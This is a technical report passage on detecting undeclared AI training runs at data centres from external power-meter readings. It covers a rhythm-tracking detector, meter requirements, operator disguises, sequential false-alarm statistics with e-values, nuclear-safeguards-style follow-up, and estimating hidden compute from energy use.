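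Most steps of an affected job were slow by a similar amount. A steady delay like this lowers a run's step frequency but does not make it vary during the run. The frequency varies because of problems that appear and disappear as the run goes on. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which overheated chips, busy processors and congested network links cut training speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on training with 504 GPUs, cites a finding that 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had components that slowed down without failing. The average delay was about 35%. Temperature changes over the day have a smaller effect, of 1–2%.

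The usual way to find a weak rhythm is to analyse a long recording, which separates frequencies finely, but this works less well when the rhythm drifts. A five-minute recording can distinguish frequencies about 0.003 cycles per second apart. If a run slows from 1.0 to 0.8 steps per second during those five minutes, its rhythm moves across about 60 bands of that width, and none of them stands out.

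### Following a moving rhythm

The detector uses short recordings to locate the rhythm roughly, then links them together. For a five-minute trace with 20 readings a second, it works as follows:

1. Cut the trace into 16-second frames, each starting eight seconds after the one before. This gives 36 overlapping frames.
2. Calculate the spectrum of each frame, which shows how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency. Keep the 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, which are 1/16 of a cycle per second apart.
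3. Compare the strength of each frequency with the median for that frame.
4. Find the path through the frames that collects the strongest frequencies without moving around too much.

The comparison in the third step gives each frequency a contrast,

L = ln(S / S_median)

where S is the strength of the fluctuation at that frequency and S_median is the median of the 23 strengths in the frame. A contrast of 0 means that the frequency is typical of its frame, and a contrast of 2 means that it is about 7.4 times as strong as the median. Since each frame has its own median, a general rise in activity doesn't look like a rhythm. This is important because the simulated serving fluctuates more in total than training does over this range. It spreads the fluctuation over all the frequencies, however, so its contrast is only about a tenth of training's.

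The detector then calculates the score

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ × Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

N is the number of frames, and k_j is the index of the path's frequency in frame j. L(k_j, j) is the contrast at that point. The second sum counts the frequency steps the path takes between frames, and λ is the penalty per step. Kimpson and colleagues set λ to 1. The maximum is over all possible paths.

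Suppose there are only three frames, and the contrasts at three neighbouring frequencies are as follows:

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| High | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The best fixed frequency is the high one. Its contrasts add up to 4.1, so its score is 4.1/3, or about 1.37. A path that starts at the middle frequency and then moves to the high one has contrasts that add up to 2.0 + 2.1 + 1.9 = 6.0. Subtracting a penalty of 1 for its single step gives a score of 5.0/3, or about 1.67. The detector reports the higher score.

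Without the penalty, a path could jump to the strongest frequency in every frame, so pure noise would also score well. The penalty subtracts 22 from the score for a jump from one end of the 23 frequencies to the other, which is more than any single frame is likely to add. The path can still easily follow a rhythm that moves by about one frequency step per frame.

There are 23^36 possible paths through 36 frames, or about 10^49. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. It goes through the frames in order and keeps, for each frequency, only the best path that ends there. In the small example, the best totals after two frames are 1.1 for paths ending at the low frequency, 2.4 at the middle and 3.1 at the high. For the third frame, the program extends only these three paths. Engineers have used the same technique to track submarines by sonar, and physicists have used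 it to search for gravitational waves.

Every trace has a best path, even a trace that contains no training. In one example, simulated serving scored 0.73 because the path linked chance fluctuations. The detector therefore raises an alarm only if V exceeds a threshold, about 0.91 in the main tests.

### Detection when nobody is hiding

In the main tests, the hidden run replaces the declared serving and takes over its 90% share of the AI workload's peak power. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 five-minute traces with the hidden run and 200 without it, and set the detection threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 1%.

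They measured drift as the standard deviation of the step frequency, and varied it from 0 to 1.5 steps per second. The tracker detected every training run when the drift was at most 0.4, 99% of runs at 0.8, and 96% at 1.5. If a run normally completes one step per second, slowdowns of tens of percent correspond to a drift of a few tenths. Overheating and congestion are therefore likely to cause much less drift than the highest values tested.

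Two fixed-frequency tests did much worse. One looks for the tallest peak in the spectrum, averaged over segments of about 51 seconds. It detected 98% of runs without drift, but only 59% at a drift of 0.1 and 23% at 0.4. The other, a harmonic F-test, requires the rhythm to stay exactly constant throughout the recording. It never detected more than 3% of runs, because the length of a training step varies slightly even without drift.

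Kimpson and colleagues also built a near-optimal test that uses the average spectra of both kinds of trace, which a real overseer would not have. It detected every run at every level of drift, so the tracker's detection rate is at most four percentage points lower.

The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from only 200 traces of permitted work, no more than two of which exceeded the threshold. The true rate could be anywhere between about 0.3% and 3.6%. At 3.6%, an overseer who tests every five minutes would get about ten false alarms a day, instead of about three at 1%.

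The high detection rates also apply to a site devoted almost entirely to the hidden run. In the cloud provider's building, the training tenant may have a quarter of the chips or fewer. The tracker still detected every run when the run's share fell to 20%, but small training and fine-tuning jobs used the freed power and may have set off the alarm. In a separate test with unrelated work in place of those jobs, three classifiers that combine several features of the trace detected every simulated run that made up half of the metered load. Kimpson and colleagues did not try smaller shares in that test.

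### How good the meter has to be

Kimpson and colleagues repeated the test with slower meters, with meters that report averages, and with equipment on the supply line that suppresses some frequencies. The false-alarm rate was again 1%.

| Simulated meter | Training runs detected |
|---|---|
| 2, 5, 10 or 20 instantaneous readings a second | Nearly 100% |
| 1 instantaneous reading a second | 33% |
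| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 1 second | 32% |
| 20 instantaneous readings a second, behind equipment that removes 90–100% of any rhythm near 1.0–1.2 cycles per second | 45–63% |

They conclude that a meter should take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. Equipment that removes only half of the rhythm hardly affects detection, but power supplies designed to smooth out training swings could remove far more.

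Two readings a second are enough only if the meter lets fast fluctuations through. At that rate, the tracker found the faster half of the simulated runs only through aliasing, which made them appear at false, lower frequencies. Many meters prevent aliasing by filtering out fast fluctuations before sampling. With a sharp filter of this kind, the faster runs would disappear from the readings, and the meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

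These requirements are modest. According to Cheerla, the instruments that grid operators use to study oscillations report 30 or 60 times a second. Utilities also have their own reasons to monitor these frequencies. Southern Company, a US utility, limits the rhythmic part of a facility's power to 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second. Enforcing such a limit requires a suitable meter where the site connects to the grid, and an inspector might be able to use that meter too.

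Ordinary grid telemetry, at one reading a second, is too slow for the tracker but may be useful if it covers several sites. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, developed a method that checks whether the power of several data centres moves together, as it might if one training run spanned them all. It calculates how much of the total variation a single shared pattern can explain. If N sites vary equally and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the share is

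(1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N

The share is a third for three independent sites and rises to two-thirds when each pair has a correlation of 0.5. The method also shows which sites contribute most to the shared pattern. Chaudhary and colleagues tested it on a simulated grid with three AI data centres, assuming that synchronised episodes last 10–30 seconds. Shared patterns of demand can also make the sites' power draw correlate, so they measure the usual level of correlation first. An inspector could use this method to look for a run split between sites, but it would not help with a run at a single site.

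### When the operator tries to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise, with 46 settings in total. Under seven of the eight, the fixed-frequency tests missed a large share of the five-minute windows. The tracker caught at least 95% of windows in 43 of the 46 settings.

Two of the three exceptions slowed training. One hid 24% of windows but made each training example take about 2.6 times as long to process, and the other hid 12% but made each example take about 4.8 times as long. The third was a form of the only kind of disguise that worked well against the tracker. It hid 55% of windows without slowing the chips down, and another form of the same disguise hid 73%.

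This disguise makes the model improve less for each example it processes, rather than slowing the processing. To measure this effect, Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens, using a single A100. The form that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more computation than normal training to reach the same result. The form that hid 73% needed 93% more, which would extend a ten-day run to a little over 19 days.

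An operator could somewhat reduce the extra computation that the disguise requires. When Kimpson and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for the disguised and normal runs, it fell from 93% to 81%. They did not retune the form of disguise that needs more computation, and they do not know whether the increase would be similar for a frontier model, which may be ten thousand times as large as the one they tested.

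The overseer can also improve the detector a little by adding up the evidence from all paths, instead of using the score V, which depends only on the single best path. On a fresh set of traces, this raised the detection rate from 45% to 61% for the first form of the disguise and from 28% to 36% for the second. Most of the windows that V missed were still missed. But an overseer who watches for a whole day can combine many windows and would catch most of these runs.

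The tests assume the operator knows the detector and its threshold, but they try each disguise only on its own and don't cover disguises that nobody has thought of.

### Permitted work that looks like training

The detector responds to a regular rhythm, whatever produces it. To find out how much this matters, Kimpson and colleagues used three classifiers. Two of them combine up to eight features of the trace, including the tracker's score, and the third is a random forest that works from the shape of the power waveform. On simple traces of either training or serving, all three separated the two perfectly. They then simulated five loads that do not train a model:

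- a run that goes through every part of a training step but discards the update
- a program that only computes gradients
- a non-AI program with a similar cycle
- a power controller that switches up and down 0.4 times a second
- serving in which requests arrive in regular bursts

All three classifiers labelled at least 97% of the traces of each load as training. Some of these results were inevitable. In the simulation, for example, a run that discards its updates has the same power trace as a run that keeps them. This is also true in reality, and a better algorithm wouldn't help, because any detector that uses only the trace must treat workloads with identical traces alike.

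Legitimate work that repeats at regular intervals could be mistaken for training. This is a more serious concern than fake training runs, which someone hiding a real one has little reason to stage. Kimpson and colleagues mention constantly busy servers that only process prompts, and bulk jobs such as evaluating a model on thousands of test questions. Both repeat similar forward passes and may do so at nearly regular intervals. A tenant who declared only serving could easily run such jobs.

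The hardware can also produce a rhythm in power draw. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured one between 0.31 and 0.45 cycles per second. It came from the card's own power management and appeared whenever the load varied. The rhythm in Dominion's records, at 0.40 cycles per second, is in the same range, so an overseer could not tell from frequency alone whether it came from a training run or from power management. The size of the fluctuations might distinguish them, since the controllers on different cards work independently and their fluctuations should partly cancel across a large site.

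Physicists who search for gravitational waves keep lists of frequencies at which their own instruments produce false signals, and they ignore any signal at those frequencies. An overseer could compile a similar list for each site. Compiling it would require access to the site's hardware, and the detector would miss any training run whose signal fell at the listed frequencies.

The overseer could instead set the threshold from recordings of the site's permitted work, including its bulk jobs. But if those jobs have a strong rhythm, they will score high, and a threshold set above their scores may also let training through. This is the silent failure that Kimpson produced on a single accelerator. It may be better to have tenants declare rhythmic jobs in advance, so that the overseer can check whether the rhythm starts and stops with the declared job.

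### How realistic the simulated traces are

The model of training comes from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. They chose a range of 0.5–1.5 steps per second because reports on grid disturbances had linked AI data centres to oscillations near one cycle per second. They had no public measurements from the newest data centres, and took the model's other values from studies of GPUs and power records of scientific computing systems.

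The typical 30% drop in power between phases is probably a conservative estimate. *EasyRider* reports that large clusters can shed 80–95% of their load within a fraction of a second. Krajacic and colleagues use a square-wave profile that falls by half in their grid simulations, and they cite reports of swings between 10% and 100% of the rated load. A deeper drop would make training easier to detect.

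The detector searches for step frequencies of 0.3–1.7 cycles per second, which looks optimistic because some training steps last longer than the roughly three seconds this range allows. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), which is about the risk to electricity grids, considers steps of up to ten seconds. *Malleus* (2024), which describes a system that keeps training efficient when some chips are slow, includes measurements of a 110-billion-parameter model with even longer steps. The table compares published figures with the detector's range.

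| Source | Length of a cycle | Cycles per second | Within the search range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used by Kimpson and colleagues | 0.7–2 seconds | 0.5–1.5 | Yes |
| Dominion's grid records, in Cheerla | 2.5 seconds | 0.40 | Yes |
| *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* | 1–10 seconds | 0.1–1 | Partly |
| Krajacic and colleagues | 1–20 seconds | 0.05–1 | Partly |
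| Choukse and colleagues | About a second to tens of seconds | About 1 to less than 0.1 | Partly |
| *Malleus*, with no slow chips | About 19 seconds | 0.05 | No |

A slow run may still be visible in the search range, because a power trace that switches sharply between two levels also contains overtones at multiples of its basic frequency. Krajacic and colleagues give the size of each component as

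A_h = (4 × P_f / (h × π)) × |sin(h × π × D)|

where P_f is half the swing from peak to trough and D is the share of each cycle spent at high power. The basic rhythm has h = 1, and the overtones have h = 2, 3 and so on. Take the run with 400 billion parameters on 16,000 chips, whose steps last six seconds. It completes 0.17 steps per second, which is too slow for the detector. If it spends 70% of each step at high power, however, the component with h = 2 is 59% as large as the basic rhythm, and at 0.33 cycles per second it falls just inside the range.

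This won't work for a 19-second step, which is longer than a 16-second frame. The overseer would have to search lower frequencies too and use longer frames. A five-minute window would then contain fewer frames, and the rhythm would have more time to drift within each one. Kimpson and colleagues mention this option but did not test it.

The model of serving has less support. Ko and Zhu did not provide one because they assumed that serving would run on separate, less power-hungry equipment, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own. Its average load is half of the main job's peak power, and token generation typically makes it fluctuate by 40% of that peak. New prompts add brief bursts at random, about once every 12 seconds. Kimpson and colleagues deliberately made the fluctuations large to make serving a difficult background. But large random fluctuations may be less of a problem for this detector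 than small regular ones, and the only regular ones in the model come from the small permitted training jobs.

Measurements could show whether real serving is more regular than this. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) notes that researchers know much more about the power behaviour of training than of serving, but better models are starting to appear. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) fits a model to power traces from real servers as they switch between prefill, decode and idling, then adds up the load of many simulated servers to estimate a whole facility's. Running the tracker on traces like these would be a harder test of its false-alarm rate.

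No such test can replace a recording of a real multi-GPU run through an external meter. Kimpson and colleagues plan to make one but do not yet have the equipment. Measurements from a single chip are a poor substitute because a chip running alone never has to wait for others. One fully loaded A100 drew about 370 watts, and its draw varied by only a few watts with the rhythm of the training steps.

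Even a successful recording at one site would not give the overseer a threshold for another. The 0.91 figure comes from simulated serving, and each real site has its own mix of jobs, cooling and power equipment. Kimpson and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from the site's own recordings, provided the overseer knows that those recordings contain no training. An inspector might be able to watch the operator make such a recording on a single accelerator, but with a facility meter the inspector would have to be sure that no chip in the building was training.

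## Setting alarms and following them up

To set a threshold, the overseer scores many windows of permitted work and decides what share of them it will accept flagging. With 5,000 recorded windows and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold goes just below the 50th highest score. Chance affects which scores are near the top, so the true rate in later use would probably lie between about 0.7% and 1.3%.

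Recording 5,000 five-minute windows takes more than 17 days, and the overseer has to be sure that nobody trains in secret during that time. Kimpson and colleagues could simulate as many windows as they liked. For a real site, they suggest that the overseer might instead generate artificial traces from each observed trace and compare the observed trace with them.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the 288 windows in a day produce about 2.9 false alarms per meter. A site that does only permitted work would have a day without false alarms about once every 18 days. A cloud provider with 100 meters would have nearly 300 false alarms a day. To cut the rate to one per meter per month, the overseer would need a threshold that only one permitted window in 8,640 exceeds, and 5,000 recordings are too few to locate that threshold.

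### What a flagged window means

Suppose that one window in 1,000 contains hidden training, and that the detector flags 97% of those windows and 1% of the others. Among 100,000 windows, 100 contain training, and the detector flags 97 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 permitted windows. Only 97 of the 1,096 flagged windows contain training, or about 9%. The general formula for this share is

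π × d / (π × d + (1 − π) × f)

where π is the share of all windows that contain training, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

A more sensitive detector would hardly help. Catching all 100 training windows would raise the share of flagged windows that are genuine only to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. This share also depends heavily on π, which the overseer has to guess. If one window in ten contained training, it would be 92%. A provider with other reasons to suspect a tenant should therefore take an alarm from that tenant's servers more seriously than the same alarm from a tenant picked at random.

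Training windows also tend to come together, so a whole day of readings can show whether a site is training even when a single window can't. If one window in 1,000 contains training, for example, one site in 1,000 might be training all day. The detector would then flag about 279 of that site's 288 windows, but only about three at each of the other sites.

### From single windows to a running product

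The simplest way to combine windows is to count the flagged ones each day. If permitted windows exceed the threshold independently of each other, ten or more will do so on fewer than one day in a thousand, so the overseer could raise an alarm when the count reaches ten.

This works only if the overseer fixes the time of the count in advance. Someone who checks after every window and stops as soon as the count looks suspicious has many more chances of a false alarm. Statisticians have long known this as "sampling to a foregone conclusion", according to Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives an example with eight coin tosses, seven of them heads. The p-value, the usual measure of evidence against a fair coin, is the probability that a fair coin would give a result at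 least this extreme. It is 3.5% if the experimenter planned to toss the coin eight times, but 7.8% if the plan was to stop after five heads in a row.

An overseer would rather watch continuously and raise the alarm as soon as there is enough evidence. Kimpson and colleagues use a method that allows this. They first give each window a conformal p-value, which ranks its tracker score V among those of 5,000 reference windows of permitted work:

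p = (1 + number of reference scores ≥ V) / 5,001

If the new window contains the same kind of work as the reference, its score is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 ranks, so p is 0.01 or less about 1% of the time.

The next step turns p into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 when the site does only permitted work. Ramdas and colleagues explain e-values as bets. The overseer pays one dollar for a ticket that pays out e dollars, and if the work is permitted, the ticket is worth no more than its price. Kimpson and colleagues use the formula

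e = 1 / (2√p)

According to *E-values* (2019), a decreasing function of p can serve this purpose if the area under its curve between 0 and 1 is at most 1. For this function, the area is exactly 1.

| Reference windows that score at least as high | p | e |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/5,001 | 35.4 |
| 49 | 0.01 | 5.0 |
| About a quarter | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| About half | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| All 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

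A window that beats all 5,000 reference windows gets an e-value of only 35.4, although 1/p is 5,001. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* explains that 1/p is what the overseer would have won with the best possible bet, chosen after seeing the result. The formula for e has to be fixed beforehand, so it gives a smaller value.

Finally, the overseer multiplies the e-values together, like a gambler who stakes all the winnings on the next bet:

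M = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ

Ville's inequality, which *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) states in a general form, limits the probability of a false alarm. If the site does only permitted work, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 0.001, the overseer raises the alarm when M reaches 1,000. The limit applies however long the overseer watches, so the overseer can check M after every window without pushing the probability of a false alarm above α.

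No single window can set off this alarm, because e is never more than 35.4. Two consecutive windows that are more extreme than everything in the reference can, because 35.4 × 35.4 is about 1,250. An obvious training run could therefore trigger the alarm within ten minutes. If a window with a p of 0.5 came between those two, the product after all three would be only about 884, which is too low to trigger the alarm. If every window had a p of 0.01, the alarm would go off after five windows.

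### A day-long test of the hardest disguise

Kimpson and colleagues tested this method on the only kind of disguise that had hidden a large share of windows from their tracker. They simulated 200 day-long training runs for each of two forms of the disguise, and 2,000 days of permitted work.

| Time watched | Runs flagged, form needing 267% more computation | Runs flagged, form needing 93% more computation |
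|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 3 hours | 95% | Not reported |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

Three of the 2,000 permitted days set off a false alarm, a rate of 0.15%. The 95% confidence interval, 0.05% to 0.44%, includes the intended rate of 0.1%. A simpler rule, which counts flagged windows at a fixed time, gave two false alarms but caught fewer of the disguised runs.

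The product does not tend to grow for 25 of the 200 runs in the second form, so this test would not flag them however long the overseer watched. Their step frequencies made them particularly hard to tell from permitted work. The tracker flagged no more than 2% of windows in 15 of the 200 runs, compared with 1% of windows in permitted work.

A run can also escape detection if the bet is poorly matched to its values of p. Suppose one window in every ten has a p of 0.01 and the other nine have a p of 0.5. The tracker flags this run ten times as often as permitted work, but the product still shrinks, because every ten windows multiply it by 5 × 0.71⁹, or about 0.22.

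The overseer could bet on the number of flagged windows instead. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* gives the formula for such a bet. If permitted work exceeds the threshold in 1% of windows and the overseer expects training to do so in 10%, each flagged window multiplies the product by 0.10/0.01 = 10, and each unflagged one by 0.90/0.99 = 0.91. For the same run, the product would reach 1,000 in about four hours. Since the overseer does not know what kind of run to expect, it could split its first dollar between the two bets and add up the winnings. Ramdas and colleagues call this standard technique the method of mixtures.

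If the tracker flagged a run in 2% of windows, the product would still take about six days on average to reach 1,000, even with a bet designed for that rate. The overseer would also need to know the false-alarm rate precisely. If it were actually 1.5% instead of 1%, a product designed for 2% would tend to grow at honest sites too.

### When the run starts later

The simulated runs were already under way when the overseer began to watch. A real overseer does not know when training will start, and the product of the e-values usually falls before then. About three-quarters of permitted windows have a p above 0.25, which lowers the product. The e-values still average about 1 because a few large ones offset the many small ones, but a typical permitted window multiplies the product by about 0.82.

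After a full day of permitted work, the product would typically be around 10⁻²⁴. A run that exceeded the entire reference in every window would then take 18 windows to set off the alarm, which is an hour and a half instead of ten minutes. A well-disguised run might take days.

The overseer can avoid much of this delay by starting a new product every day, each with a starting value of 1. Every new start carries its own risk of a false alarm, so one meter could produce a false alarm about every 2.7 years. Starting every hour would catch new runs sooner but could cause up to nine false alarms a year.

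### Windows that resemble each other

*Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) shows that the false-alarm guarantee holds if each p-value is valid given everything that came before, which is a weaker condition than full independence between windows. For example, the probability of a p-value of 0.01 or less must be at most 1%, even for an overseer who has seen all the earlier windows.

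Real sites could easily break this condition. For example, a tenant might run a permitted bulk job for just under five hours every 20 days, with a regular rhythm that pushes every window during the job above the threshold. If no other windows exceed it, the false-alarm rate per window is 1%, as intended. But once the first few windows of a job have exceeded the threshold, the next ones almost certainly will too. The product therefore passes 1,000 during nearly every job, and the site has a false alarm about every 20 days, which is 50 times the promised rate of one day in 1,000.

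Kimpson and colleagues kept the smaller jobs behind the meter unchanged throughout each simulated day. This made the windows within a day related to each other, but false alarms still stayed close to the intended rate. The researchers warn that false alarms at a real site could be more closely related, for example if the same background work continues for weeks. To confirm directly that false alarms occur on only one day in 1,000, the overseer would need several years of recordings from that site on days without hidden training.

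Overlapping windows cause a similar problem. Kimpson's monitor for a single accelerator uses five-second windows that start one second apart, so neighbouring windows share four-fifths of their data. Multiplying their e-values would count much of the same evidence several times.

Later windows are also all compared with the same 5,000 reference windows. If those happen to have unusually low scores, every later window will look a little too suspicious. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, calculated that sharing a reference set gives any two p-values from permitted work a correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of reference windows. With 5,000 reference windows, the correlation is only 0.0002, but it affects every pair.

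Reusing the same reference observations can raise the false alarm rate over long periods. Bates and colleagues studied Fisher's test, an older method that adds the logarithms of the p-values. They showed that a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 20% when there are three times as many new observations as reference observations. With five-minute windows and 5,000 reference observations, an overseer would reach that point after 52 days. For a single day, their formula gives about 5.5%. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) gives a higher threshold for Fisher's test that corrects for the shared reference.

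The running product is less sensitive to this problem because it normally shrinks. For permitted work, −ln p averages 1, and the product tends to grow only if this average exceeds about 1.39. Chance variation in a reference of 5,000 windows would typically shift the average by only about 0.014. A bulk job that the reference hardly covers could shift it by much more.

None of these methods works if someone chooses which windows to count. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* warns that no statistical method based only on the data can cope when the collector has removed inconvenient observations. An operator could do this by switching off the meter for supposed maintenance whenever the readings looked bad, so the overseer needs to investigate unexplained gaps.

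### Watching many sites

An overseer who starts a new product for each of 1,000 meters every day, and raises an alarm when a product reaches 1,000, should expect up to one false alarm a day on average. If one site in 1,000 were training under the harder form of the disguise, the test would detect it on 87% of days, and about 47% of alarms would be genuine, compared with 9% for single windows.

Raising the alarm level to 10,000 would cut false alarms to at most one every ten days. An obvious training run would need only one more window to reach that level, because three windows that beat the whole reference give a product of about 44,000. Disguised runs would take longer, and some might no longer reach it within a day. The overseer can also choose the level based on how many alarms its inspectors can investigate. If they can investigate ten a month from 1,000 meters, the overseer can accept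 one false alarm per 3,000 meter-days, which means an alarm level of 3,000.

Bates and colleagues suggest controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged cases that are innocent, when each follow-up is costly, as in checks for bank fraud. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, becomes less strict as more cases look suspicious. *E-values* shows that the reciprocal of an e-value can serve as a p-value, so an overseer could apply the procedure to the reciprocal of each site's end-of-day product. With 1,000 sites and a target of 10%, the overseer would flag a single site only if its product was at least 10,000, but would flag five sites if each had a product of at least 2,000.

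False alarms at different sites may have a common cause. If a provider updates its serving software, the power draw could change at dozens of sites and set off many alarms at once. The overseer should check for such a change first, although one training run spread across several sites could also set off alarms together.

An agreement would probably have to set an acceptable number of false alarms, since inspectors and operators have different interests. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent. In 1977, an advisory group recommended numerical values for four detection goals, including the probability of a false alarm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accepted the numbers as provisional guidelines, not requirements, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

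### What to do after an alarm

Kimpson compares an alarm from his declared-work check to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material or misusing equipment. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines an anomaly as an unusual observable condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion about a state. An anomaly gives inspectors a reason to investigate but does not prove a breach. *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution* states that anomalies normally have innocent causes and that the purpose of follow-up is to find out how significant they are.

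The glossary also describes an earlier stage, the "safeguards implementation issue", which covers anything that needs clarification or follow-up. The IAEA assesses each issue to decide whether it is a possible anomaly. A new alarm from a power meter seems closer to an issue. It would become a possible anomaly if follow-up failed to explain it, since the IAEA lists unresolved questions among its examples of possible anomalies.

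The overseer can start by checking a second sensor, which may not require telling the operator anything. The second sensor should be prone to different errors from the first. Running another algorithm on the same power trace adds little, because a load with a training-like rhythm is likely to cause a false alarm there too. The overseer could instead use a current probe on a few of the suspect accelerators to check for the optimiser update, which a bulk evaluation job does not have.

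Suppose 47% of the meter's alarms are genuine, and the probe flags 90% of training and 5% of permitted work. If the probe's errors are independent of the meter's, about 94% of the alarms it confirms will be genuine. If the probe flags the permitted jobs that set off false alarms on the meter as often as it flags training, the figure stays at 47%.

Next, the overseer can ask the operator or tenant for an explanation. Kimpson mentions two innocent possibilities, an honest mistake and a necessary departure from the declared work. An explanation is more convincing if the tenant recorded it before the alarm. Some nuclear operators report their activities to the IAEA in near real time by sending "mailbox declarations" to a secure electronic mailbox, typically so that inspectors can visit at short notice. AI tenants could report the start time and type of every bulk job in the same way.

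If there is no earlier record, the overseer can ask the tenant to repeat the job and check whether the same rhythm appears. A match would show only that the tenant's explanation is possible, because the tenant may have run something else with the same rhythm the first time.

Re-running recorded work is a stricter test, but it requires records made before the alarm, such as those from network taps. The overseer would choose records from the hours in question rather than at random. A successful re-run shows that the declared work took place, but another job may have run alongside it. So the overseer should also compare the re-run's power trace with the original, preferably after re-running the work on the same kind of hardware.

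Inspection is the most intrusive step. The IAEA's rules require at least 24 hours' notice for complementary access, a type of visit that goes beyond routine inspections. But inspectors already at a site for certain other visits can ask to see another part of it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. Depending on the location, inspectors may look around, examine records, take samples and apply seals.

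Even a two-hour delay before an inspection would give a data-centre operator time to stop a training job and delete the model. Inspectors would therefore depend largely on evidence that the operator could no longer change, such as the overseer's own power recordings and hashes of network traffic. A cloud provider can act faster because it controls the hosts, but if it suspends a tenant after every alarm, it will often cut off an honest customer.

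The IAEA lists denial of access and tampering with its equipment as possible anomalies in their own right. Under similar rules for AI, an operator that refused to let inspectors in or interfered with the meter would have to explain that too, even if nobody had shown that it trained a model.

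## Bounding how much undeclared computation could have run

An alarm may show that something undeclared ran, but not how much. A power meter records all the energy the chips used, including any that went into hidden work, but converting that energy into a number of operations is difficult.

### One energy total, many amounts of work

Over a period of time, the equation P = r × F + P₀ becomes

E = r × C + E₀

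where E is the total energy, C is the number of operations, r is the average energy per operation and E₀ is the energy used for everything other than computation. One trillion operations a second at 1 picojoule (pJ) each draw 1 watt. On an NVIDIA A100, r can be anywhere between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ without any change in the number format, so the same energy could pay for about twice as many operations at one extreme as at the other.

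In their paper on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues split r into four factors:

r ≈ κ × α × C_eff × V²

κ depends on the number format and α on the data values. C_eff depends on the program and how far it moves data through the memory, and V is the supply voltage. Clock speed is not a separate factor. Doubling it doubles both the power used for computation and the number of operations per second, so r changes only if the voltage does.

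Kimpson and colleagues measured three of these factors by multiplying matrices on an A100. They tried 60 combinations of five number formats, two ways of storing the data and six patterns of data values. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, or about 17 billion for their 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, so they could calculate how much work the chip had done without using its counters.

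| Factor | Energy per operation, most expensive setting relative to cheapest |
|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 times |
| Data values | 1.88 times |
| Where the data are stored | 1.04 times |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 times (estimated, not measured) |

Number format matters most because arithmetic on longer numbers switches more circuitry, but the effect can be hard to see in a power reading. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM*, a 2026 paper, compared ordinary 32-bit matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA GB200 with a method that emulates it using 16-bit arithmetic. The emulation drew more power but finished in less than half the time. For large matrices, it was about 40% more energy-efficient on average.

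Data values affect power draw because a circuit uses energy when its bits flip. A stream of zeros flips no input bits, while a stream of random 16-bit numbers flips about eight with each new number. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) proposed that random inputs draw more power because they flip more bits. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews several measurements of the effect. In one, an A100 drew 67% more power with random values than with fixed ones and ran about 4% slower, so the same multiplication used about 74% more energy.

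Storage made little difference in Kimpson and colleagues' test because matrix multiplication reuses each number many times. They expect storage to matter much more for work limited by memory bandwidth, which would include decode.

They could not control the chip's clock, so they assumed that voltage could vary by 10% either side of normal, which gives a factor of (1.1/0.9)² ≈ 1.5. An operator can also change the energy per operation by limiting a chip's power. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) found that NVIDIA's H100 and H200 generally do more work per joule under a tighter limit.

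An overseer who knew exactly what ran could predict the energy well. Liu, Mo and colleagues' *Joule is FLOP* (2026) models a chip's energy use as the energy from its background power plus the energy of each arithmetic operation and data transfer, adjusted for voltage. Given the number of operations and transfers, the model's average error on an NVIDIA B200 was 0.69%. Assuming a fixed energy per operation gave an average error of 5.9% and a worst error of 25%. But Liu and colleagues got the counts by profiling the programs on the chip, and an external meter can't measure them. They also filled their test matrices with normally distributed numbers, so the 0.69% leaves out much of the effect of data values on energy use.

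### Spare energy and spare machine time

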